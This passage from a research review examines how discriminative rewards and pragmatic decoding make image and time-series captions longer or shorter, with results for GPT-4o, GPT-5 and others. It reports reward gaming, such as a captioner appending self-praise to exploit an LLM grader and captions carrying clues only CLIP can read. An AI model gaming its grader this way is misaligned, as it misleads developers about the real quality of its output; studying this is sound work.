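The choice of distractors matters because a verifier can sometimes identify the target without reading the description. When the team made distractors by shuffling or reversing the target, the verifier picked the real series 72.5% of the time with no description. Using real series with similar statistics as distractors removed this shortcut. The program also rejects any distractor that overlaps with the target for more than a fifth of its length, and it draws the three distractors from a pool of eight so that the captioner can't adapt to a fixed set.

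The captions became much shorter with training, although the setup seemed to favor overinformative ones. The reward had no term for length, and the training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The only limit was 1,024 tokens, far more than the captions needed, and the instructions asked for a detailed description that would let a reader tell the series from similar ones. The table gives results on two sets of test series. Two language models that had no part in the training tried to identify the series from the captions, and a third judged how many statements in the reference captions followed from the new ones.

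| Test series | Average length in characters, before → after | Series identified correctly, before → after | Reference captions implied, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEDTime | 1,084 → 621 | 55.0% → 70.9% | 29.6% → 40.0% |
| CaTS-Bench | 1,287 → 713 | 75.1% → 88.6% | 35.2% → 61.1% |

A shorter caption would normally imply less, so the last column suggests that training removed padding and mistakes more than useful content. The new captions also held more information about the numbers. When the team trained a separate program to reconstruct or forecast each series from its caption alone, the program made smaller errors with the new captions on all four datasets.

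Padding grew when the team trained the same starting model with a different reward, a grade from 1 to 10 that a language model gave each caption. The grader had instructions not to reward length, but 99.9% of the resulting captions ended with a passage praising the caption itself, such as a claim that it "captures every detail of the chart". Such passages took up 43.8% of the text, compared with 12.1% for the starting model and none after training with the line-up. Self-praise doesn't help a verifier choose between four series, so the line-up doesn't reward it.

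The shorter captions were still long. One of them uses 668 characters to describe a series of only 12 points and gives nine values. "It falls from 68 to 16, then recovers to about 30" might well have been enough to pick the series out of four. On CaTS-Bench, the captions were nearly three times as long as the reference captions after names and dates were removed from the references. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the captions on people, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining detail a reader would want.

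Captions were unexpectedly longer with random distractors than with similar ones, averaging 738 characters versus 667 across the two test sets, and they were worse on every measure. A random distractor often differs from the target in its overall level, so a caption that gives the approximate level already earns the full reward. The rest of the caption then has little effect on the reward, so there is no incentive to improve or remove it. Increasing the number of candidates from four to six or eight also shortened the captions, although the RSA model suggests that a larger contrast set should encourage more detail.

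The verifier had a greater effect. When the team replaced it with a model half the size, captions on CaTS-Bench grew from 1,287 characters to 1,725 instead of shrinking to 713. They were also slightly less useful to the independent models, which identified 85.0% of the series instead of 88.6%. Given reference captions that none of the trained models had written, the smaller verifier identified the right series about 44% of the time, compared with 57% for the larger one. A captioner may learn to write longer captions when its verifier is worse at identifying the series from them.

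An even smaller verifier, with 3 billion parameters, doesn't fit this pattern, since it led to captions of 959 characters. It was right only a third of the time on the reference captions, compared with a quarter for random guessing, so its choices may have been too random to provide a useful training signal. Zhang and colleagues also ran each version only once, and another run could give different lengths.

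### What decides whether descriptions grow or shrink

The experiments that report length or number of features give these changes:

| Experiment | Starting model | Listener model | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaabouni and colleagues | Random symbols, alphabet of five | Learns with the speaker | 7.6 → 27.0 symbols |
| Honda and colleagues, on the reward of Luo and colleagues | Short, generic captions | Frozen | 9.3 → 9.3 words |
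| Tsvilodub and Franke | Exhaustive captions | Learns with the speaker | 5.9 → 2.9 features |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long captions | Frozen, 14 billion parameters | 1,287 → 713 characters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long captions | Frozen, 7 billion parameters | 1,287 → 1,725 characters |

Differences between the starting models explain much of this pattern. A vague captioner has missing details to add, while an exhaustive one has few to add and many it could remove. But this doesn't explain why a model would remove details, since none of these rewards penalizes length, except in a separate test by Chaabouni and colleagues.

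A likely reason is that captioners make mistakes. In the RSA calculations, every extra detail was true, but a false detail can send the listener to a distractor. If the listener gives the target a probability of 0.9, a true detail can raise the log probability by at most 0.105, whereas a false one that halves the target's probability lowers it by 0.69. The detail is then worth including only if it is right at least 87% of the time. Under a hard reward, a false detail can still lower the reward after true details have stopped raising it.

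Errors therefore discourage saying more, even when the reward doesn't penalize it. This fits the two experiments in which captions shrank, since both used hard rewards and started with captioners that often got details wrong. It also fits the networks with no language. Their symbols had no meaning before training, so an extra symbol couldn't be false, and their reward was soft, so greater confidence always increased it. A poor listener, by contrast, encourages saying more, because it still chooses wrongly after a short description and more detail may help it.

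This explanation is tentative. No experiment here varied the starting model while keeping the listener, reward and data the same, and none tested whether errors caused the shortening. If the explanation is correct, a captioner that rarely makes mistakes would gain less by shortening its descriptions. Newer, more accurate models could be slower to lose surplus detail under the same reward.

The starting model also limits what training can find, because reinforcement learning can only reward captions that the model happens to write. Honda and colleagues argue that this is why ordinary captioners lose their rarer words. Jia and colleagues found a similar limit in a captioner rewarded according to how similar the pictures retrieved by its caption were to the original. The trained model did better than its starting model when each wrote one caption per picture, but the starting model overtook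 it once both could write enough captions and keep the best. Training had apparently made some good captions more likely without adding new kinds.

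## Captions generated with adjustable pressure to discriminate

Developers can also make captions more distinctive without retraining the captioner. In a method called pragmatic decoding, a listener influences the choice of words while the captioner writes, and a single number sets how much influence it has. Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. Because the captioner stays the same, researchers can increase the listener's influence and compare the captions for the same pictures. In the training experiments, it was harder to separate the effect of the reward from the habits of the starting model.

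### From whole captions to single characters

In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, Andreas and Klein (2016) had a captioner write 100 captions for a clip-art scene. A separate listener model then scored how well each caption distinguished the scene from a distractor. People picked the right scene 81% of the time with the highest-scoring captions, compared with 64% for ordinary ones.

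The winning caption also had to have a reasonably high probability under the captioner. Andreas and Klein warned that without this condition, the result could resemble language drift. They also relied on the captioner's probability to keep the system from saying too much. A caption's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so every extra word lowers it.

Choosing among finished captions doesn't help if none of them mentions the right detail. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies the pressure to each word. The method divides a word's probability given the target by its probability given the distractor raised to an adjustable power. If both pictures show a bird with a white belly, "white" gets a low score. On 1,000 pairs of similar photographs, people's accuracy at picking out the target rose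 from 52.5% with the ordinary captioner to 74.1% with this method. The ordinary captioner had given both photographs the same caption in more than half of the pairs.

The method sometimes produced repetitions such as "green green green". Captions also became less relevant and less grammatical when the distractor was an unrelated picture, even though an ordinary caption would have been enough to tell the two pictures apart. This is probably because the ratio has no upper limit. A listener's probability can't rise above 1, but a captioner can always raise the ratio by finding a word it would be even less likely to write for the distractor.

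*Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference* (Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts, 2018) applied the RSA model to each character of a caption. A captioner that chooses among about 30 characters, instead of 20,000 words, can consider every option at each step. The method added a detail when it changed "a double decker bus" to "a red double decker bus", but it replaced one when it changed "the dog is brown" to "the head of a dog".

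### How the adjustable listener works

Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023), in *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*, combined word-by-word pressure with a separate listener. At each step, an ordinary captioner proposes 256 ways to continue its unfinished captions. CLIP compares each continuation with the target and nine distractors, and the program keeps the 16 with the highest scores. The score is

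$$P_L(t \mid u)^{\lambda} \; S_0(w)^{1-\lambda}$$

where $S_0(w)$ is the captioner's probability for the next word $w$, and $P_L(t \mid u)$ is the listener's probability for the target after reading the caption so far, including $w$. At $\lambda = 0$ the listener has no influence. At $\lambda = 1$ the captioner still proposes the candidates, but its preferences among them no longer count. In the terms of the RSA section, the informativeness weight is $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ and unusual wording is the cost.

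Suppose the target is a red bus among nine other buses, and the captioner has written "a". It gives "large" a much higher probability than "red" as the next word, but "red" would help the listener more. The table uses invented probabilities and adds a third candidate, "tomato", which makes no sense here but is associated by the listener with the bus's shade of red.

| Next word | Captioner's probability | Listener's probability for the target | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 1 |
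|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "large" | 0.6 | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "red" | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.40 |
| "tomato" | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.13 | **0.45** |

"Red" overtakes "large" when λ reaches about 0.72, and "tomato" overtakes "red" at about 0.98. The first change makes the caption more informative, but the second makes it nonsensical to a reader while only slightly increasing the listener's confidence. "A large bus", "a red bus" and "a tomato bus" are the same length, so more pressure to discriminate doesn't necessarily make captions longer.

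The same value of λ can mean very different amounts of pressure in different systems. As with the CLIP reward in the RSA section, the published formula has no multiplier for the matching scores. With ten pictures, the target's probability could then never exceed 45%, so λ would have to be close to 1 to matter much. Andreas and Klein also define λ the other way round, as do Vedantam and colleagues, so that lower values mean more pressure. Comparing methods therefore requires looking at their captions.

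### Ten similar pictures

Fried and colleagues tested their method on ImageCoDe, a collection of sets of ten similar images. People had written captions for some of the images after seeing the whole set. The team used only the sets of still pictures, because its models did badly on the sets of video frames even with the human captions.

CLIP would be a poor evaluator of captions it had helped choose. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues had dealt with a similar problem by training the evaluating listener on different data from the captioner. Fried and colleagues went further and used a different kind of model, ALBEF, which they trained on ImageCoDe's human captions. They also used GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Finally, for 100 sets, they had three people per caption choose a picture and rate the caption's fluency from 1 to 5.

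The team adapted the two older word-by-word methods to the same captioner and set the pressure for all three methods to whatever worked best for ALBEF on separate pictures. It then lowered the pressure on the older methods until their perplexity was about as low as the new method's, and tested them again.

| Source of captions | ALBEF's accuracy | People's accuracy | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
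| Ordinary captioner | 54.2% | 48.7% | 4.80 | 99 |
| Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, best pressure for ALBEF | 64.3% | 50.7% | 2.87 | 2,703 |
| Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, reduced pressure | 62.9% | 53.3% | 4.23 | 447 |
| Vedantam and colleagues, best pressure for ALBEF | 77.5% | 54.0% | 3.59 | 4,094 |
| Vedantam and colleagues, reduced pressure | 73.2% | 63.7% | 4.54 | 367 |
| CLIP listener, best pressure for ALBEF | 77.3% | 65.7% | 4.07 | 380 |
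| People | 74.2% | 81.7% | 4.76 | 138 |

When ALBEF's accuracy determined the pressure, people did 12 to 15 percentage points better with the CLIP listener than with the older methods. Fried and colleagues describe the older methods' captions as so disfluent that they mislead people. But on average people did slightly better with these captions than with ordinary ones, so the bad wording seems to have cancelled most of the benefit, but not all of it.

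Reducing the pressure to discriminate in Vedantam and colleagues' method lowered ALBEF's accuracy by 4 points but raised people's by almost 10. People were then only two points more accurate with the CLIP listener's captions, a difference that could easily be chance with 300 answers per method, and they found Vedantam and colleagues' captions more fluent. The CLIP listener's main advantage is therefore that developers can choose the pressure automatically with less risk of ruining the captions.

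The older methods may be more fragile because they get their listener from the captioner itself. Suppose the captioner would write a garbled phrase with a probability of two in a billion for the target and one in a billion for the distractor. A listener based on these numbers would favour the target by two to one, even though the captioner has learned almost nothing about such phrases. CLIP compares the text with the pictures directly, which seems to protect better against bad wording.

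CLIP also offers some protection against false details. Kapur and colleagues made one detail false in each of 37 accurate captions. On average, the correct photograph fell from 17th to 31st place in CLIP's ranking.

The distractors mattered much more here than in the training experiment with 99 random photographs, where rewarding a good match with the target alone had worked almost as well. When Fried and colleagues removed the distractors from the calculation, ALBEF's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 57.5%, barely above the ordinary captioner's. Most of the useful details set the target apart from these particular pictures, which is what a cooperative speaker would look for.

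### Captions that only a model understands

Even captions generated without pressure to discriminate can work for a model but fail for people. Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Communication breakdown* with ClipCap, the same type of captioner as in the 2023 training experiment, but without a discriminative reward. They used the video part of ImageCoDe, where each set contains ten frames from the same scene. ClipCap described each target without seeing the distractors, whereas the human captioners had seen all ten frames.

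CLIP picked the right frame 27.9% of the time from ClipCap's captions and 17.4% of the time from the human ones, compared with 10% for guessing. The team then gave people 1,044 of the sets:

| Who chose the frame | With human captions | With ClipCap's captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

CLIP scored 50% with ClipCap's captions because the team selected equal numbers of sets that CLIP had got right and wrong with them. But people scored close to chance with the same captions, so ClipCap's wording must contain clues that CLIP can use and people can't. One of the captions was "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." CLIP still did better than chance when the only distractors were the frames closest to the target.

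Dessì and colleagues don't know how CLIP does this. Part of the explanation may be that ClipCap also processes pictures with a version of CLIP. If CLIP represents two nearly identical frames slightly differently, this could change ClipCap's wording in a way that CLIP can detect, even if the words don't describe any difference a person would notice.

So discriminative pressure can favour wording that already contains clues for the listener model, without having to create a private code from nothing. This is a reason to evaluate captions with a separate listener, though the results from Fried and colleagues show that a separate model may not be enough. ALBEF, which hadn't helped to write any of the captions, did slightly better with the disfluent ones from the method of Vedantam and colleagues than with human captions, while people did 28 points worse with the disfluent ones.

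Models can also miss details that people find useful. Human captions in the video sets often mentioned small details, such as a barely visible blue backpack. These captions did little to help CLIP, so a reward based on CLIP might not encourage such details even when a person needs them.

### More pressure, but not many more words

Fried and colleagues don't report caption lengths. In the example they show, the ordinary caption is "A bookshelf full of books in a library". With the CLIP listener it becomes "A wall of books in a library blurred by lights", which is two words longer. The human caption has 29 words and gives the number and position of the lights. For the video frames, human captions averaged 23.2 tokens and ClipCap's averaged 11.4. When pictures are this similar, a cooperative speaker may need to say much more than these captioners do.

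*Decoding, Fast and Slow* (Zarrieß, Buschmeier and colleagues, 2021) reports caption lengths for the character-by-character method, tested on 1,000 photographs, each with two similar distractors, at three levels of pressure. These are the results when the program kept several unfinished captions at each step. The last column counts words that never appeared in the training captions.

| Pressure | Model listener's accuracy | Words per caption | Similarity to human captions (CIDEr) | Unknown words in 1,000 captions |
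|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 10.4 | 77.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 63.1% | 10.4 | 70.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 10.4 | 58.9 | 32 |
| 5 | 70.4% | 10.9 | 48.1 | 199 |

The listener's accuracy rose by 16 points, while the captions grew by only half a word and became more repetitive. Multiplying the average caption length by the average share of different words in a caption gives a rough estimate of 8.7 different words without pressure and 8.4 at the highest pressure, so the extra half word was probably repetition rather than additional detail.

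Captions grew more when the program kept only the best character at each step. Their average length rose from 11.3 words to 13.1 at the lowest pressure, and by the same estimate, more than half of the increase was repetition. Stronger pressure didn't lengthen them further, and they averaged 12.9 words at the highest level.

In one example, an ordinary caption about people riding horses became "two brown hornes grazing in a fenced grassy field". The new caption is one word shorter and more specific, but it contains a misspelling. Zarrieß and colleagues also say that some of the added details, such as "fenced", are inaccurate. They avoided most of the misspellings by applying the pressure only to the first letter of each word. At the highest setting, this change reduced the number of unknown words from 199 to 8 and lowered the listener's accuracy only from 70.4% to 66.9%.

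Schüz and Zarrieß (2021), in *Decoupling Pragmatics*, found that very strong pressure can lower even a model listener's accuracy. They adapted the older methods to short descriptions of objects in photographs. For descriptions of people in one collection, moderate pressure with the method of Vedantam and colleagues raised a separate model's accuracy from 75.0% to 80.6%. Stronger pressure lowered it to 79.1%, and it dropped sharply as the pressure approached its maximum. A useful change could be as small as replacing "traffic light" with "red light".

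At high pressure, captions therefore typically fail by becoming garbled, repetitive or false, rather than by including too much true detail. A fluency rating can detect the first fault but would miss a well-written sentence with six unnecessary facts. None of these experiments counted how many details a listener needed, so they can't rule out some overinformativeness. As in the early training experiments, imitating short human captions probably also kept the captions short.

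### Newer uses of the same idea

Recent systems still adjust captions as they write them, but often for other purposes. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) describes methods that use CLIP to fit a caption more closely to its picture, and others that use contrastive decoding to focus the model on the picture's important parts. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) compares a model's predictions for the next word with its predictions for a different picture, much as Vedantam and colleagues did, but to suppress words the model would write whatever the picture showed. According to the paper, this leaves all the essential visual information intact, but that is strictly true only if the two pictures have nothing in common. If both contained a dog, the comparison would also count against "dog".

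These methods can help remove stock phrases, but they don't address whether a reader needs the remaining details. *Group-based Distinctive Image Captioning with Memory Difference Encoding and Attention* keeps the original aim of telling similar pictures apart, but uses a trained model that highlights objects found in only one picture of a group.

Training can lengthen descriptions in a way these decoding experiments didn't. Wright and Suhr rewarded their already wordy vision-language model based only on whether a model listener's final choice was the right object. Its descriptions grew from 15.4 words to 18.1, whereas most of the long captions in the previous section shrank. In a sample of 50 descriptions, the average number of unnecessary words rose from 13.4 to 15.0. People's accuracy at finding the right object nevertheless rose from 75.2% to 86.0%.

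## How general-purpose models describe things to people

General-purpose vision-language models, such as those behind chatbots that can discuss pictures, often say much more than a listener needs. No study in this section reports that its models were trained with a discriminative reward. The models therefore give a baseline for how much extra detail other parts of training can produce.

### Too long and still not enough

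In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured how often people could find an object from a model's description and how many of the words helped them. Their dataset, RefOI, has 1,485 photographs, each with one target object. About two thirds also show another object of the same type. For each target, the team collected three typed and two spoken descriptions from people, which had to be precise enough for someone else to find the object.

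OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and seven open models described the same targets. Most were given the photograph with a red box around the target, and the default instructions were to write a description that would let another person distinguish the target from everything else in the photograph. Human listeners then looked at the photograph without the box and clicked on the object they thought was described, or answered that nothing fitted the description or that several objects did. If the description identified one object, annotators marked the words that helped to find it.

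| Source of descriptions | People found the object | Unhelpful words | Several objects fitted | Found when another object of the same type was in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default instructions | 59.8% | 89.8% | 24.0% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o, asked to be brief | 51.7% | 52.8% | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, brief and step by step | 65.6% | 65.7% | 17.4% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o, brief and Gricean | 63.5% | 62.4% | 19.8% | 52.0% |
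| People, spoken | 92.2% | 9.2% | 0.7% | 91.7% |
| People, typed | 89.3% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 88.3% |

The share of unhelpful words covers only descriptions that identified an object, so even when GPT-4o succeeded, most of its words were unhelpful. Some of these words came from stock openings such as "The object in the red box is", which is useless to a listener who can't see the box. The annotators marked any word that helped, even if it wasn't strictly necessary, so an unneeded colour could count as helpful if it made the search easier.

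GPT-4o described one cupcake in 36 words, mentioning its flower-shaped yellow frosting, green frosting leaves and yellow sprinkles but not its position. One person called it "The upper left yellow cake." If the other yellow cakes in the photograph had the same decoration, GPT-4o's description would have fitted them too. A description can be both too long and insufficient when it gives many details that the distractors share but omits the one that identifies the target.

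Mentioning frosting leaves and sprinkles could easily distinguish this photograph from 99 random ones, but the listener had to pick one cake out of several in the same photograph. Other surplus words were padding. For example, the open model LLaVA-34B described a cookie on a cooling rack and added that the rack is "a common tool used in baking".

The errors suggest that GPT-4o usually recognised the object but failed to say which one it was. Listeners found 83.3% of its targets when no other object of the same type was in view, but 48.1% when there was one. People's spoken descriptions worked almost equally well in both cases. People relied heavily on position, while the models tended to use combinations of visual features such as colour and shape.

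Ma and colleagues also compared how people and models choose between features. They made 625 images, each showing two shapes that differed by varying amounts in size, shade, roundness and position. People chose a phrase such as "the smaller one" or "the left one" more often when the difference it described was more obvious. The probabilities that three LLaVA models gave to the same phrases changed much less. The test didn't include GPT-4o, so it helps explain the cupcake description only indirectly.

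### Asking for fewer words

The brief instructions were to use the fewest words that would still identify the object. GPT-4o's descriptions then contained a much smaller share of unhelpful words, but listeners found fewer of the targets and more often reported that several objects matched the description. GPT-4o had evidently cut necessary details as well as unnecessary ones.

The team then added either "Think step by step" or an explanation of Grice's maxims to the brief instructions. Both additions helped people find more of the objects than the brief instructions alone did, but they also raised the share of unhelpful words, which Ma and colleagues describe as a trade-off. Compared with the default instructions, though, the descriptions were more successful and had a smaller share of unhelpful words. Even with these prompts, GPT-4o remained far behind people.

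Kapur and colleagues studied how GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, describes whole photographs. Its ordinary description of the three girls playing a video game has 76 words, compared with 9 in the human caption and 19 in the composite of five captions. It covers each girl's clothes, the stool, the wall and the "warm and soft" lighting.

Unlike the padded paraphrases, GPT-4o-mini's ordinary descriptions were very specific. With these descriptions, CLIP ranked the right photograph 8th out of 5,000 on average, compared with 12th even for the composites. But their advantage over single human captions almost disappeared when Kapur and colleagues used smaller contrast sets. With three random alternatives, the right photograph's average rank was 1.004 for GPT-4o-mini's descriptions and 1.016 for the human captions, so a short caption was nearly always enough to identify it.

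Kapur and colleagues showed 30 participants 30 photographs each, with two descriptions per photograph, and asked which description they would rather receive if they couldn't see the picture. Participants preferred the composites both to the original captions and to padded paraphrases of similar length. However, because raters often use length as a shortcut when judging quality, the researchers had warned participants that a long description might contain less information than a short one, and had asked them to take that into account. The experiment shows that people value specificity when they are looking for it, but they might choose differently without the warning.

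GPT-4o-mini's specificity also depended on how the team asked for shorter descriptions. Asking it to be "as concise as possible" improved the right photograph's rank by about two places. With a 200-character limit, the photograph ranked about ten places lower than with the concise request, and Kapur and colleagues say the difference remained when they compared descriptions of matched length. They suggest that a request for concision lets the model select the most important details, while a fixed limit may make it cut details arbitrarily.

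The published examples suggest that the concise descriptions may also have stayed specific partly because GPT-4o-mini removed so little. For a photograph of a man with a hot dog, the ordinary description has 72 words, the concise one 54 and the limited one 32. The concise version still comments on the lighting. The limited version keeps the man's glasses, cap and shirt, the toppings, the greenery and the storage bin, so the limit didn't cause a very arbitrary cut in this case.

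More specific descriptions aren't always better. Kapur and colleagues warn that the most discriminating description could be an accurate but possibly unreadable and irrelevant list of every visible object. If the contrast set is large enough, a discriminative reward with no penalty for length could favour such a list.

### Why CLIP scores don't measure helpfulness

GPT-4o's default descriptions in RefOI averaged 80.8 on CLIPScore, a common measure based on CLIP, while people's spoken descriptions averaged 71.6. Yet people found the object far more often from the spoken descriptions. A text can fit a photograph well without identifying the object the listener should choose.

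Comparing CLIP scores across pictures, as Kapur and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring discrimination. But CLIP handles spatial relationships poorly, and people in RefOI relied most on position. A reward based on CLIP may therefore undervalue phrases like "upper left" and encourage a captioner to list visual features instead. CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens, so Kapur and colleagues had to leave longer descriptions out of their analysis.

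The result also depends on which pictures are in the contrast set. If the set had fewer bathrooms with green walls than with two toilet seats, "a bathroom with a green wall" would count as more specific than "a bathroom with two toilet seats", even if the opposite were true of bathrooms in general. Kapur and colleagues expect such accidents to average out over thousands of captions, though they could still distort the reward for a single caption.

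Using a listener model that points to the object doesn't solve the problem. The one Ma and colleagues tried, CogVLM-Grounding, found 64.6% of the targets from people's spoken descriptions, while human listeners found 92.2%. On average, it agreed with people about only 69% of the models' descriptions. When a description is ambiguous, such a listener may choose the most prominent object. If that object is the target, a vague phrase like "the cookie" would earn the full reward, even though a person would have to ask which cookie.

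### Tests of newer models

Researchers testing newer models have mostly used repeated reference games, in which two partners describe the same objects to each other over several rounds. People usually begin with long descriptions and shorten them as they agree on names. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used ten tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. The partners took turns describing them and learned after each turn whether the listener had chosen correctly.

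| Partners | Words per description, first → last block | Accuracy, first → last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20 → 6 | 81% → 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 58 → 56 | 56% → 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | Not given → about 30 | 54% → about 70% |

GPT-5's long descriptions eventually worked very well for another copy of GPT-5, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 did much worse. One reason may be that people mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", while pairs of GPT-5 models usually described the shapes and rarely used an analogy alone.

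In a second experiment, the team told GPT-5 to use very short descriptions and analogies. Messages in mixed pairs became about as short as those between people. Accuracy improved slightly over the default instructions but remained well below that of human pairs, so extra words can't have been the main obstacle. The result also casts doubt on using a copy of the speaker in place of a human listener, because two copies can understand each other well in words that don't work for people.

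Other experiments also found that newer models are wordy. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of GPT-5 models with recordings of human pairs playing a tangram game. The models used about 59 tokens per turn, and the people used about 7. The models needed slightly fewer turns, but by the published totals they still used about 129 tokens per round, compared with 21 for people. The models succeeded in 95.0% of rounds, and the people in 99.8%. *TRACE* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and Conwell that tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Pairs of these models also failed to develop shared names as people do.

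In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5.2 could describe 12 baskets to people. In the first of four rounds, pairs with GPT-5.2 as the speaker were about as accurate as human pairs (85% versus 80%) but used twice as many words. GPT-5.2's descriptions in that round seem to have been sufficient but much longer than people needed.

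Accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points per round, while human pairs' accuracy rose above 90%. The researchers attribute the fall to GPT-5.2 describing baskets in the wrong order and changing its wording between rounds, rather than to the length of its descriptions. People rated their AI partners below 3 out of 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, compared with more than 4 for human partners. Those ratings may reflect the mistakes as much as the extra reading. In a few follow-up games between models, conversations that included Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 were also wordy.

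The instructions in that experiment already asked for concise messages. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger instructions would work better, using pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 models. The milder prompt asked the models to be informative but concise. The stronger one told them to keep descriptions as short as possible and use just one or two words in later rounds.

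With the milder prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710. The stronger prompt reduced these averages by 63% and 76%, respectively. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 was using fewer than three words per basket, with 97.5% accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 92.5%, and some of its labels may have become too vague to distinguish such similar baskets. The prompts also differed in other ways, such as the required output format, so the instruction to use fewer words may not explain the whole change.

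These results suggest that newer models also write longer descriptions than necessary, as GPT-4o did. GPT-5.5 responded to a specific request for concision, but a general one wasn't enough. It's less clear whether newer models leave out necessary details as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-5.2 did well with people in its first round, but it was describing baskets, which is a different task from describing objects in ordinary photographs. GPT-5.5's successful short descriptions were written for another copy of GPT-5.5, so they may not work as well for people.

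Newer models don't necessarily write less in text conversations either. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures how many more characters an answer uses than a minimal sufficient answer. In its published top ten, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score, about 23 excess characters, while GPT-5.2 had about 87.

### Where the extra words may come from

The text that models learn to imitate is one likely source of overinformative descriptions. CogVLM-Grounding, which learned to match phrases to parts of pictures, wrote short descriptions such as "A yellow taxi cab." Only 26.4% of the words in its successful descriptions were unhelpful, though listeners found just 26.7% of the targets. Its training differed from GPT-4o's in too many ways to isolate the effect of learning from phrases.

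In a more controlled comparison, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports training the same vision-language models on either an existing dataset or a version curated for concise and correct answers. At 4 billion parameters, the paper's figures for cost and accuracy imply that the model trained on the existing data wrote answers almost twice as long. The model trained on curated data was also 14 percentage points more accurate. DatologyAI was testing its own curation method, and the tests mostly measured whether answers were correct, not how the models described things to a listener. Still, the comparison shows that training data alone can substantially change how much a model writes.

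Rewards based on people's preferences may also favour length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways models earn rewards without doing what developers intended, describes the most common way as exploiting writing style, especially length. Raters struggle to judge complex answers and often score longer ones higher. According to DatologyAI, Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning from human feedback in chat models. DatologyAI knows of no equivalent result for vision-language models.

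Measurements of preferences show a weaker bias toward length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that people's preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model's choices were 7.5% longer on average, and it chose the longest of five answers 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But even a slight preference for length could have a large effect if training optimises strongly for it, just as a small advantage for one wording can make an RSA speaker choose it almost every time.

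Developers have also started to correct for this bias, sometimes too much. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models wrong answers to school maths problems along with correct answers of about 171 or 477 words. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when that answer was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Preference training therefore doesn't always push models towards longer answers, but these reward models may differ from the ones companies used to train GPT-5 and similar systems.

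Ma and colleagues suggest that feedback from AI models may be another cause, but their results offer little support for this. They base the suggestion on MiniCPM-V, an open model trained with such feedback, which tended to list every available detail. With the default instructions, 93.0% of the words in its successful descriptions were unhelpful, but the figures were nearly the same for LLaVA-34B (92.9%) and InternLM-XComposer (92.8%), and the researchers list neither as having had reinforcement learning. Such feedback could still add to the problem, because AI judges often prefer longer answers, according to DatologyAI.

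Wang and colleagues come closest to the hypothesis when they suggest that models may be wordy because their training rewards success without penalizing length. They point to *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, in which models learned shorter shared names when the reward included a penalty for length. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues only observed a finished model. GPT-5's long descriptions could equally come from detailed training data, from raters who prefer longer responses, or from a combination of causes.

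Even knowing that a developer had used a discriminative reward wouldn't tell us whether it made the descriptions longer or shorter. Such a reward shortened the time-series captions from Zhang and colleagues and lengthened the object descriptions from Wright and Suhr. Both were still wordy after training, so someone who saw only the finished text might blame the reward in both cases.

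## Reward designs that represent what the listener needs

Discriminative rewards don't account for reading time or the reader's purpose. Researchers have tried to include them by penalizing length, specifying the question that matters to the reader, checking which questions a caption can answer, and predicting where a listener would look after each word.

### A price on length

The simplest way to discourage long descriptions is to penalize them in the reward. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trains captioners to write detailed descriptions of images and videos. Its main reward depends on how many questions about the picture a language model can answer from the caption alone. A captioner can raise this reward by mentioning everything a question might cover. Without a length penalty, captions kept growing during training, and more than 30% of them were cut off at the maximum length.

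The team therefore added a reward for staying within a limit. If $n$ is the number of tokens in the caption, the reward is

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le 2048 \\ 1 - \dfrac{n-2048}{1024} & \text{if } 2048 < n \le 3072 \\ 0 & \text{if } n > 3072 \end{cases}$$

A caption of 2,560 tokens, for example, gets 0.5. The program multiplies this number by a weight and adds the result to the main reward. With this addition, captions settled at a stable length and did about as well on several video tests. The program also generated captions about 9% faster during training.

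However, the 2,048-token limit is roughly 1,500 English words, so a captioner could use 200 words where 10 would be enough without losing any reward. The length term prevents runaway growth, but it isn't designed to prevent ordinary overinformativeness.

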